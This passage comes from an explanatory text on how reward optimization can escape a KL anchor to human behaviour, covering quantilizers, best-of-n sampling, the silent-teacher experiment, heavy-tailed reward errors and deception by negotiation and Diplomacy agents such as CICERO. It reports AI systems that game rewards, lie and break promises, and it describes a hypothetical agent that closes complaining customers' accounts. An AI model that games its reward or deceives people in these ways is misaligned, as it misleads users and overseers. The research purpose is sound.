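A system can also exploit a reward without training, by producing many candidate answers and keeping one that scores well. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analysed a cautious form of this in a 2016 workshop paper. Her *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected reward and samples at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. With q = 0.1 it samples from the top 10%, with q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a pure maximizer.

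Because the selected actions make up a fraction q of the base distribution, each becomes at most 1/q times as probable as before. This leads to Taylor's theorem. Let c be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers have never thought of. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base distribution

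MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer can do at most 10 times the expected damage of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected reward than a q-quantilizer. Because we don't know how much damage each action does, a rule that made some action more than 1/q times as probable as in the base distribution would break the guarantee if that action caused all the damage. Every safe rule must therefore stay within this limit, and the way to earn the most reward is to give the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

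With q = 0.1, the quantilizer lies about the battery at most 10% of the time, and it reaches that ceiling if lies are the highest-scoring answers. With q = 0.01, the ceiling is 100%. If lies score highest, they make up the entire top 1% of answers, so the quantilizer always lies, with a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats. The probability of the meaningless string is practically zero in both cases, since it is at most 100 times e^-400.

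Unlike the KL penalty, a quantilizer puts a ceiling on how much more probable an answer can become, whatever the size of the reward. If the flawed reward model gave the string an advantage of 500 points, the penalty would fail even at β = 1, because 500 is more than 400. The quantilizer would rank the string first and still almost never choose it. The penalty has a similar ceiling only if the rewards are bounded. If they span 1 point, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable, which is 7.4 times at β = 0.5 and 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

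The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If people often lie in some situation, the guarantee allows a quantilizer built on their behaviour to lie up to 1/q times as often there. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In repeated games, the factors multiply. If a fraud takes three messages, each chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer, each message can be up to 10 times as likely as in the base distribution, and the whole fraud up to 1,000 times as likely.

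In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) analyzed when quantilization should help and then tested it. He divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit part, which they left out. He assumes that the implicit part lowers the performance of the human demonstrations by at most k on average. If that part can only do harm, a q-quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. For example, if 1% of the demonstrations are lies and each lie does 10 points of harm that the explicit reward omits, k is 0.1 and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 1 point on average.

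The guarantee doesn't hold under other assumptions. If the implicit part can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If its harm has a limit but its benefit doesn't, either pure imitation or pure optimization has a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks, changing the explicit reward in each to make it misleading. A car meant to reach a finishing line was rewarded for moving right, and a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the explicit reward was the score, but true performance was the score minus a penalty for time spent trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. The full sets ranged from 380 demonstrations for pinball to 3,835 for the robot.

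Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the explicit reward in all three tasks and scored badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it each time. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizers did substantially better only in the hopping robot task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. So the experiment supports staying near human behaviour more clearly than it supports picking the best of that behaviour. We can also learn little about lies from it, because the exploits were physical tricks.

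### Picking the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and much more common. The anchor generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing any weights. OpenAI used it with n = 64 for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, and the result outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

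If 1% of the anchor's samples are lies, a set of n = 100 samples contains at least one lie with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the reward model always scores a lie highest, the system lies in 63% of its answers, even though the anchor still writes every sample and only 1% of them are lies. The figure is 47% with 64 samples and reaches 99% with 459.

Researchers long gave the KL divergence between the selected answers and the anchor as

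ln n − (n − 1)/n

which for n = 100 is 3.6 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them better. However many samples one takes, the most that selection can do is make the better output certain, which costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, meanwhile, grows without end.

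It is nearly exact when every answer is rare and n is small enough that the samples hardly ever contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. Long answers often meet this condition because there are so many ways to word them.

In the battery example, the difference comes from what else the reward model selects for. If it distinguishes only between lies and honest answers, and ties are broken at random, raising the rate of lying from 1% to 63% produces a divergence of about 2.3 nats. A reward model that gives every answer its own score also selects for wording, length and tone, which raises the divergence towards 3.6 nats. A measured divergence therefore doesn't show how much of the change is an increase in lying.

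OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats by this method would take about 60,000 samples per answer. The 1% lie would almost certainly appear among them, about 600 times on average. The chance that the meaningless string appears even once is about e^-389.

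## Whether the anchor stops exploits no human would write

The anchor is a prediction of what people would write, but it gives some probability to text that no one would write. It may therefore be less effective against gibberish than is usually accepted, even by people who doubt that it prevents lies. The 400-nat penalty on a meaningless string supports the usual view, but that figure assumes that the anchor gives the string almost no probability.

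### What a predictor can't rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that training by reward can exploit this. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful predictor has little evidence about what people would do, so it must leave some probability for many actions they would never take. It should especially avoid ruling out simple behavior, such as repeating one action forever, because simple patterns are usually the better guess when evidence is scarce. An optimiser can then find whichever of these behaviors scores well and make it far more probable. They add that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are themselves simple, because a short program can search for the actions that earn the most reward and take them.

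The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, partly because pretraining and the penalty measure divergence in opposite directions. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something people did write, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never write. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5% to an action people never take. In the direction that pretraining measures, the model's divergence from people is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the model incurs no KL penalty, yet its divergence from people in the direction that the penalty measures is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

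### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove their result for an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis, halves a program's starting weight for each additional bit of length, and updates the weights as data arrive. Trusted people choose the first actions, and the predictor learns from those actions. Then an agent takes over, with a limit on its total divergence from the predictor.

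They prove in Theorem 1 that once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can come as close as we like to the maximum reward while its divergence from the predictor stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the new event and the level of reward to reach, but not on how long the policy runs afterwards or how well the people behaved.

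The proof pairs each program that predicts people well with a second program that makes the same predictions until the new event, then switches to maximising reward. Both programs fit the data so far equally well, so the second has less weight only because it is longer. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program has at least 2^-20, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. Across all the pairs, the predictor therefore gives at least about a millionth of its probability to the reward-maximising behavior. The penalty for switching to that behavior is then at most ln(2^20), about 14 nats, however long the behavior continues. A real program for the switch would need far more than 20 bits, but the penalty would still apply only once.

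More training data helps very little. As data accumulate, the simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe. This raises the limit, but in the long run the limit grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent could also imitate people until an unprecedented event occurs and save its whole allowance of divergence for that moment.

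They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, because anything impossible under the anchor stays impossible for any policy at a finite divergence from it. They show that total variation distance, another common measure, does much worse. Under a limit on that distance, only actions that maximise the reward become more probable, even if the anchor imitates people perfectly.

### A teacher who says nothing

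Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with no training beyond pretraining. Their policy wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the anchor. A separate program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the policy's reward.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't find a good value. Either the policy found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three policies with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of those four because it learned to get much less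 reward than the others.

With 20 nats, the teacher ended up giving empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit in the conversation, and the policy made room for more by changing from double to single line spacing. With 10 nats, it didn't change the spacing and couldn't make every reply empty, but it used nearly all its budget to make empty replies more likely.

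With GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, the untrained Mixtral teacher won 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 84.7% with the 10-nat policy. The 10-nat policy won 82.3% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy. The tighter budget therefore helped, but even at 10 nats the trained teacher was much worse than the untrained one.

This exploit seems alien because the teachers stayed silent even after a student had written "I didn't want to bother you," though people do sometimes answer with silence. Ten nats cover only what the anchor does at least once in about 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that such teachers are that common among people. They infer that the policy was further from people than from the model of people. They didn't count silent teachers in the training data, so the inference rests on their judgement.

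The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. In the theory, the behaviour is simple because it maximises the reward. Silence was simple and well rewarded, but it was simple for a different reason. The anchor was also a raw pretrained model, and a model trained to answer helpfully might give persistent silence a much lower probability.

### Why total divergence matters

The policy's empty replies added to the divergence mostly at the beginning of a transcript. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so each further one adds little.

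The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence available per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Twenty nats over 512 tokens averages less than 0.04 nats per token. A developer who watched only that average could think the model had barely changed, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

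### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy replaces the anchor with a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had described in 2022. A standard Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all its hypotheses about people. The cautious imitator keeps only the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action a the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

ν(a) = min over plausible hypotheses h of h(a)

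When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator takes no action and asks a person for help.

If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrators, and no policy within the limit can do anything they would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The true description can be made as likely as one wants to be among the plausible hypotheses, but this requires keeping more of them. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number even over an infinite lifetime.

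Suppose three plausible hypotheses assign probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 1% to the teacher staying silent permanently, and 1%, 2% and 5% to the teacher making a false claim about a phone's battery. The imitator uses the lowest probability in each case. It assigns zero to permanent silence, so the policy can't choose silence however high the reward. It assigns 1% to the false claim, so the policy can make that claim every time with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

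The guarantee therefore covers only what the demonstrators never do. Cohen and colleagues state this condition, trusting the demonstrators only to avoid the specific outcomes that the designers want to prevent. People lie, so every plausible hypothesis about them gives lying some probability, and even a perfect version of the remedy would leave the model able to lie. The guarantee would cover lying if the demonstrators never lied, but nobody could collect a web-sized training set from such people.

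The remedy is also still theoretical. The exact imitator would need far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend the obvious approximation, a group of separately trained models, for situations where a mistake could be catastrophic. They add that keeping a system from radically inhuman behavior could limit how far it surpasses people.

### Scoring errors with heavy tails

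A penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward, even if the anchor is a perfect imitation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error X, and ask how common very large errors are. They call the error heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

This means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

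Suppose the chance that one of the anchor's answers has an error above x is 1/x². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 2 points, with a divergence of only 0.006 nats. If it gives answers with errors above a million one time in a million, the gain is again about 2 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.00001 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore raise its average reward by any amount with almost no divergence. It is no more useful than the anchor, because it still answers as the anchor does nearly all the time.

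This trick fails if errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more useful without limit. But they think real errors are probably not independent of usefulness, because answers that fool a reward model may tend to be worse.

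The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores looked normal, but Starling's were less clear. The researchers also used a search program to find strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model gave it a probability of about e^-1340. Using this string in 1% of answers would have raised the KL divergence from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

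For this reward model, then, the anchor made meaningless strings a very poor way to gain reward. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so a better exploit may exist. Rewards from real activities may also be heavy-tailed, as trading profits are. Capping the reward removes the problem, but a trading system with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

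### How strong the penalty is in current training

All of this assumes that developers use a penalty. They usually still do when training on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without one, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model.

The penalty is often small or absent in training on checkable outcomes, such as correct answers to maths problems. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical β and calls 1 "far above" common values. Lambert reports that Open-instruct, a public collection of training code, uses 0.05, and he describes several recent recipes with no penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without a penalty or a reference model. Lambert and his colleagues tried a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that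 work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

Lambert says that developers of such agents now worry more about drift between the model in training and the copy that generates the agent's answers. The two can differ slightly because the copy runs on different software or uses slightly older weights. New methods ignore tokens on which the two disagree too much. This keeps training stable, but it doesn't tie the model to human text, because both can move away from the anchor together.

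Where a small penalty remains, we can estimate how much divergence it allows. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy can gain at most 1 point by leaving the anchor, so the best policy diverges by at most 1/β. That is 20 nats at β = 0.05, the same as the larger budget in the teacher experiment, and 25 nats at β = 0.04. Many recipes rescale their rewards, so the real limits differ. But 20 nats is far too little for a policy to switch to the meaningless string, and more than enough for it to switch to a lie that appears in one in 10,000 of the anchor's answers.

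Some developers also move the anchor during training by replacing it with the current policy, which is called a *reference reset*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in training on human preferences, resets worked better than lowering β, either from the start or gradually. If each round of training reaches its best policy, i rounds with resets produce the same policy as one round from the original anchor with β divided by i. In the earlier battery example, five rounds with β fixed at 0.5 would raise the rate of lying from 7% after the first round to 99.6% after the fifth.

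### What keeps a model close without a penalty

Training by reward tends to leave a model near its starting point, even without a penalty for moving away. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) showed this by training a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, with a reward that recorded only success or failure. For the same improvement on the new task, training by reward changed the model less and did less damage to its other abilities than training on example answers did.

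To find the cause, the researchers compared four training methods, which differed in whether the model learned from its own answers and whether it also learned from wrong answers. Only the use of its own answers made a difference. They also trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, where calling a 4 an 8 counted as correct because both are even. Many different policies can do this task perfectly. Training by reward moved the network towards policies close to the one it started with, while the result of training on examples depended on which labels were chosen.

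This tendency affects which of several equally successful policies a model learns. If honest answers and lies both earn full reward, training does little to change a model that starts out honest. But if only a lie earns full reward, the closest fully successful policy is one that always lies. Unlike the penalty, the tendency doesn't subtract from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point, so a small advantage in reward can be enough to move it if training continues for long. The tendency should still favour lies over gibberish wherever both would succeed, because lies are closer to where the model starts.

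Most of a model's predictions barely change in comparisons made before and after training by reward. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, examined a model with 32 billion weights after maths training with each of two methods. With DAPO, which has no KL penalty, the model's probabilities stayed almost the same at more than 83% of token positions. With SimpleRL, which is more restrictive, they did so at more than 98%. Training on example answers changed many more positions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found that training by reward changed the model's preferred token at only 1–4% of positions. The new choice was nearly always among the original model's top five, and on average it ranked second.

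Freezing most of a model's weights may have a similar effect. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained a 7-billion-weight model on a preference reward while adjusting only about 0.2% as many weights as it contains. The model beat an OpenAI model in 48.2% of comparisons when trained without a KL penalty, and in 46.7% when trained with a standard one. They suggested that the frozen weights made the penalty unnecessary, but they lacked the hardware to test this by training all the weights. The comparisons also measured the quality of the answers, not how close the model had stayed to its anchor.

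### Strange plans in ordinary sentences

Changing a few words can redirect a whole answer. Akgül and colleagues replaced the original model's tokens with the trained model's only where the two differed, and the original became exactly as accurate as the trained model. Random replacements at those positions didn't help. The Alibaba team also did the reverse, and a small number of the original model's tokens was enough to bring the trained model's accuracy back down.

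In these maths problems, the redirected answers were better. But the same mechanism could produce an exploit that no person would think to carry out, described in sentences that anyone might write. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent closes the account of every customer who has complained, which also closes the complaint, and sends each customer a polite email. Companies close accounts and send polite emails every day, but no employee would deal with complaints this way.

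Suppose the plan involves 20 decisions, and the anchor would make each of them one time in four. The whole plan then has a probability of about one in a trillion under the anchor, but the penalty for making it certain is only 28 nats, compared with 400 for the meaningless string. If the agent writes 5,000 tokens while carrying out the plan, that is about 0.006 nats per token. The true penalty may be even lower, because once the record shows several closed accounts, the anchor may well predict that the agent will close the next one, just as Mixtral came to predict more silence.

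*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing a policy into a part that writes text and a part that makes decisions, such as whether to stop. When a penalty is summed over tokens, the penalty for changes in the writing grows in proportion to the text's length, but a changed decision is penalized only once. The agent could therefore write emails of any length without adding to the penalty, provided it worded them the way the anchor would.

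## Negotiation and Diplomacy agents anchored to human play

Misleading someone in a negotiation can earn points directly, so researchers can use bargaining games to test how reward affects a system that developers keep close to human behaviour. Facebook, now Meta, built two well-known examples, a 2017 agent that bargained over books, hats and balls in a few lines of text, and CICERO, a 2022 agent that played full games of Diplomacy against people.

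### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of people to divide five to seven objects by exchanging messages. Each player knew how many points each object was worth to them, but not to the other player. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, and the researchers chose the values so that the two could not both score 10. Pairs who failed to agree scored zero. The researchers paid online workers 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score, and collected 5,808 dialogues.

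The researchers first trained a small model to imitate these dialogues and no other text, so it learned all its English from people haggling over books, hats and balls. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily.

They then trained a copy on 4,086 simulated negotiations, using the points it won as the reward. They used no KL penalty, but kept the copy close to human language in two other ways. Its partner was the original imitation model, which they did not update, because training both sides had led the models away from human language. And after every four reward updates, they made one imitation update on the human dialogues.

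The strongest version of the agent also planned ahead. At each turn it wrote ten candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 10, which adds at most 1.4 nats of divergence per turn.

Lewis and colleagues expected planning of this kind to make deception more likely. A deceptive message would have a low probability under the imitation model because "users were generally honest in the supervised data", but it might earn a high reward. They give no count of lies to support the claim about honesty. If that claim is right, the anchor made deceptive messages rare but still possible. A misleading message that the model writes one time in 10 appears at least once among ten candidates 65% of the time, and one that it writes one time in 100 appears about 10% of the time.

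### The worthless books

The paper's example of deception involves four books, two hats and a ball. Only the hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. For the human, the books were worth 1 point each, and the hats and the ball were worth 2 each.

The agent opened by offering the ball in return for everything else. The human refused, saying that the ball was worth nothing to him. The agent then said that it needed the hats and that he could have the rest, and he accepted. The agent scored 10 points and the human 6. The agent had first asked for the books even though they were worth nothing to it, so giving them up looked like a concession.

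Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later conceded it. They conclude that the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

However, the agent made no false statements in this dialogue. It asked for the books without claiming to value them, so any deception was in what the request implied. A player who asked for as much as possible would have opened the same way. The only false statement came from the human, since the ball was worth 2 points to him, unless he meant that 2 points were too few to matter.

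The paper also doesn't report how many such cases there were, or how often the imitation model and the human players did the same thing. Asking for more than one wants is an old bargaining tactic that the human dialogues probably contain. The example shows that an agent trained on human haggling can use it and benefit. Without a count for the imitation model, we can't tell whether reward made the tactic more common.

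### Fooling the imitation model

The scores give clearer evidence of what the reward did. Against the imitation model, the agent with both reward training and planning averaged 8.3 points, and its partner averaged 4.2. Against people, it averaged only 4.6 points to their 4.2, because 43% of its negotiations ended without a deal. The plain imitation model failed to reach a deal with people 24% of the time, and averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8. So against people, harder bargaining did not raise the agent's average score, and it lowered theirs by 1.6 points.

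The agent often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model tended to give in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent also began some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated the people who received them. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the other player rarely keeps haggling. The researchers suggest that the agent's simulations therefore predicted that the counteroffer would succeed.

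This trick uses ordinary English, but it exploits a weakness of the imitation model. People seldom say "Deal" and then propose different terms, so the trick is closer to an alien exploit than to a human-style one. The human data kept the agent's language intelligible, but the model built from the same data was a poor substitute for a human negotiating partner.

The researchers also tested how well each version of the agent predicted what people wrote, by having it rank the real message among 2,083 human messages. The real message's average rank was 522 for the imitation model, 518 after reward training, and 860 once they added planning. Planning changed the agent's choice of messages far more than reward training did. Lewis and colleagues point out that the higher rank doesn't necessarily mean worse English, because the agent may have had a different strategy.

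### Playing like people without talking

Diplomacy also exists in a version without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a method for it called piKL. They trained a policy τ to imitate human moves, and built an agent whose own policy π maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

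where u is the expected reward, given how the others play. This is the objective used to train language models, with λ in place of β as the weight of the penalty. But piKL applies it while choosing a move, instead of using it to change a model's weights.

On each turn, the imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely moves for each player, where a move is a full set of orders for that player's units. A second network estimates how well each combination of moves would turn out. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts each player's policy to respond well to the others, subject to its own penalty for departing from human play.

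Suppose attacking a neighbour would raise the agent's expected share of the final score by 5 percentage points compared with keeping the peace. At λ = 0.1, the odds of attacking are e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as high as in human play. At λ = 0.001, they are e^50 times as high, so the agent practically always attacks if the attack is among its 30 candidates.

Jacob and colleagues measured human likeness by how often the agent's preferred orders matched those of people in 226 recorded games. They measured strength by having the agent play against six copies of the imitation policy. Without a penalty, the agent scored well but predicted people poorly. With a penalty of strength λ = 0.1, it predicted people as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker anchor, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a planner with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting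 human moves.

In chess, planning that stayed close to an imitation policy predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone. For players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, probably because people plan too, and a model that only copies their moves misses some of that planning. A model can therefore stay close to human play while pursuing a goal more effectively.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor called Diplodocus. It modeled the other players with various values of λ, up to 0.1, but chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001 after the first turn. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, its two versions averaged 26% and 27% of the score (an equal share would have been 14%). DORA, an agent trained only against itself, without human data, averaged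 13%.

Human data helped Diplodocus win mainly by letting it predict what the other players would do. Because λ was so small, the penalty hardly restrained the agent's own moves. Deceiving people requires the same kind of prediction, since a lie works only if the listener believes it and acts on it.

### How CICERO chose its words

CICERO added conversation to this kind of planning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that it played 40 games in an online league, averaged more than twice the score of the human players, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

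The opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that some players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the agent to attack it. The researchers told everyone after the games and asked permission before publishing any conversations.

CICERO has a planner, which chooses moves, and a dialogue model, which writes messages. The planner uses networks trained by reward in simulated games, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour. The dialogue model has 2.7 billion weights and learned by imitation, first predicting internet text and then almost 13 million messages from human games, so training by reward never directly reinforced its sentences.

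The reward affects CICERO's messages through the plan. The planner gives the dialogue model an *intent*, a set of moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to, and the dialogue model writes a message that fits those moves. If the intent has Austria supporting CICERO's move into Bulgaria, the message might ask Austria for that support.

To learn this, the dialogue model needed human messages labelled with intents, but some senders had lied. If the researchers had labelled each message with the moves its sender actually made, a promise of support from a player who then attacked would have been labelled "attack", and the model would have learned to promise support when it was about to attack.

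They therefore trained a separate labelling model only on cases where an automatic lie detector judged that the player had been truthful about his orders. This model labelled every message with the moves that the words suggested. A false promise of support would be labelled "support", so the dialogue model would learn to promise support when the plan was to give it. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

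The human lies stayed in the training data, but the labels changed what the model could learn from them. During play, CICERO gave the dialogue model the move it actually planned for the current turn. Before any filtering, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice maximised CICERO's honesty, but an honest message could warn a victim of an attack. Hostile intents were also unlike most of the training data, because people who plan an attack rarely say so. In that situation, the anchor makes concealment more likely than an honest announcement. Filters addressed these problems and also rejected messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

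The honesty measures covered only part of what CICERO said. For later turns, its intents came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year could reflect what people usually promise, regardless of what CICERO would later do. CICERO also recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message and played the latest version, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and then break it when another move looked better.

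CICERO's messages were also meant to influence people. It based each message on whichever of the recipient's reasonably likely moves was best for CICERO. According to Brown and colleagues, one filter favoured messages that would lead the recipient to act in CICERO's interest. Influencing someone with true statements needn't be manipulation, but they acknowledge that the same technique could be used to teach a person a skill or to cheat him out of money.

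### The charge of premeditated deception

Peter Park and colleagues disputed CICERO's honesty in *AI Deception*, which first appeared in 2023. CICERO's designers had said they trained it to be "largely honest and helpful", and one of them had said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and found what they call premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies.

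In their main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, against England. It then promised to help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. They argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it made the promise.

CICERO's design suggests another possible explanation. CICERO wrote to each player separately, and its promise was about what it would do if someone invaded. The dialogue model may have produced a typical message between allies, perhaps from an intent for a later turn, without the planner choosing to mislead England. The messages that Park and colleagues quote don't show which intents produced them, so they aren't enough to determine whether this happened.

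The two sides also mean different things by deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The designers' phrase "never intentionally backstab" refers to how CICERO chooses its messages. If CICERO talks to England as an ally would and then attacks, it can meet the survey's definition even if no part of the program planned the lie.

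The cases of betrayal are easier to explain. As Austria, CICERO attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. When Russia's player asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to betray it first. A planner that recalculates its moves and isn't bound by earlier promises will break an agreement whenever the attack looks good enough. The natural explanation is that CICERO broke its promise because of the reward and that its excuse came from imitation.

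CICERO told the outright lie after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes. A player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents contain only moves, so no intent could have made this answer true or false. The dialogue model had learned from human players, for whom a phone call is an ordinary excuse, so it could produce this lie by imitation alone. The lie may also have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

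### Counting broken promises

Judging whether an agent is "largely honest" requires rates rather than a few striking transcripts, because a player who sends thousands of messages could be honest in nearly all of them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) provides rates from 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining seats. Unlike the league players, these people knew they would face a machine. CICERO won 20 of the games.

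The researchers wrote software that extracts the moves a player promises in a message and counts a broken commitment if his actual moves differ. The human players also marked their own lies and any message they believed was a lie. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's plan before the conversation began and counted a success when the player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the plan.

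| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the sender marked as lies | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | 5.3% | not recorded | 8.6% |
| CICERO to human | 0.8% | not recorded | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% | not recorded | not recorded | 7.0% |

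The study reports that people marked 3.7% of all their messages as lies to CICERO and 0.6% as lies to other people. The table instead divides the 273 lies to CICERO and the 45 lies to other people by the number of messages sent to each. People lied more often to CICERO on either calculation. Their rate of lying to each other was below the 8% found in a sample from human-only games.

People thought that CICERO lied twice as often as other people did, but it broke fewer commitments than they did. People were also poor at detecting each other's lies. They correctly identified only five of 45, and marking 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three.

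CICERO was also less persuasive than people. CICERO and human players both tried to change the other player's move in about 8% of their messages, but CICERO succeeded with people only half as often as human players did. Players often worked out which opponents were machines and may have trusted them less as a result. CICERO may have been more persuasive in the original league games, where nobody had been warned about machine opponents.

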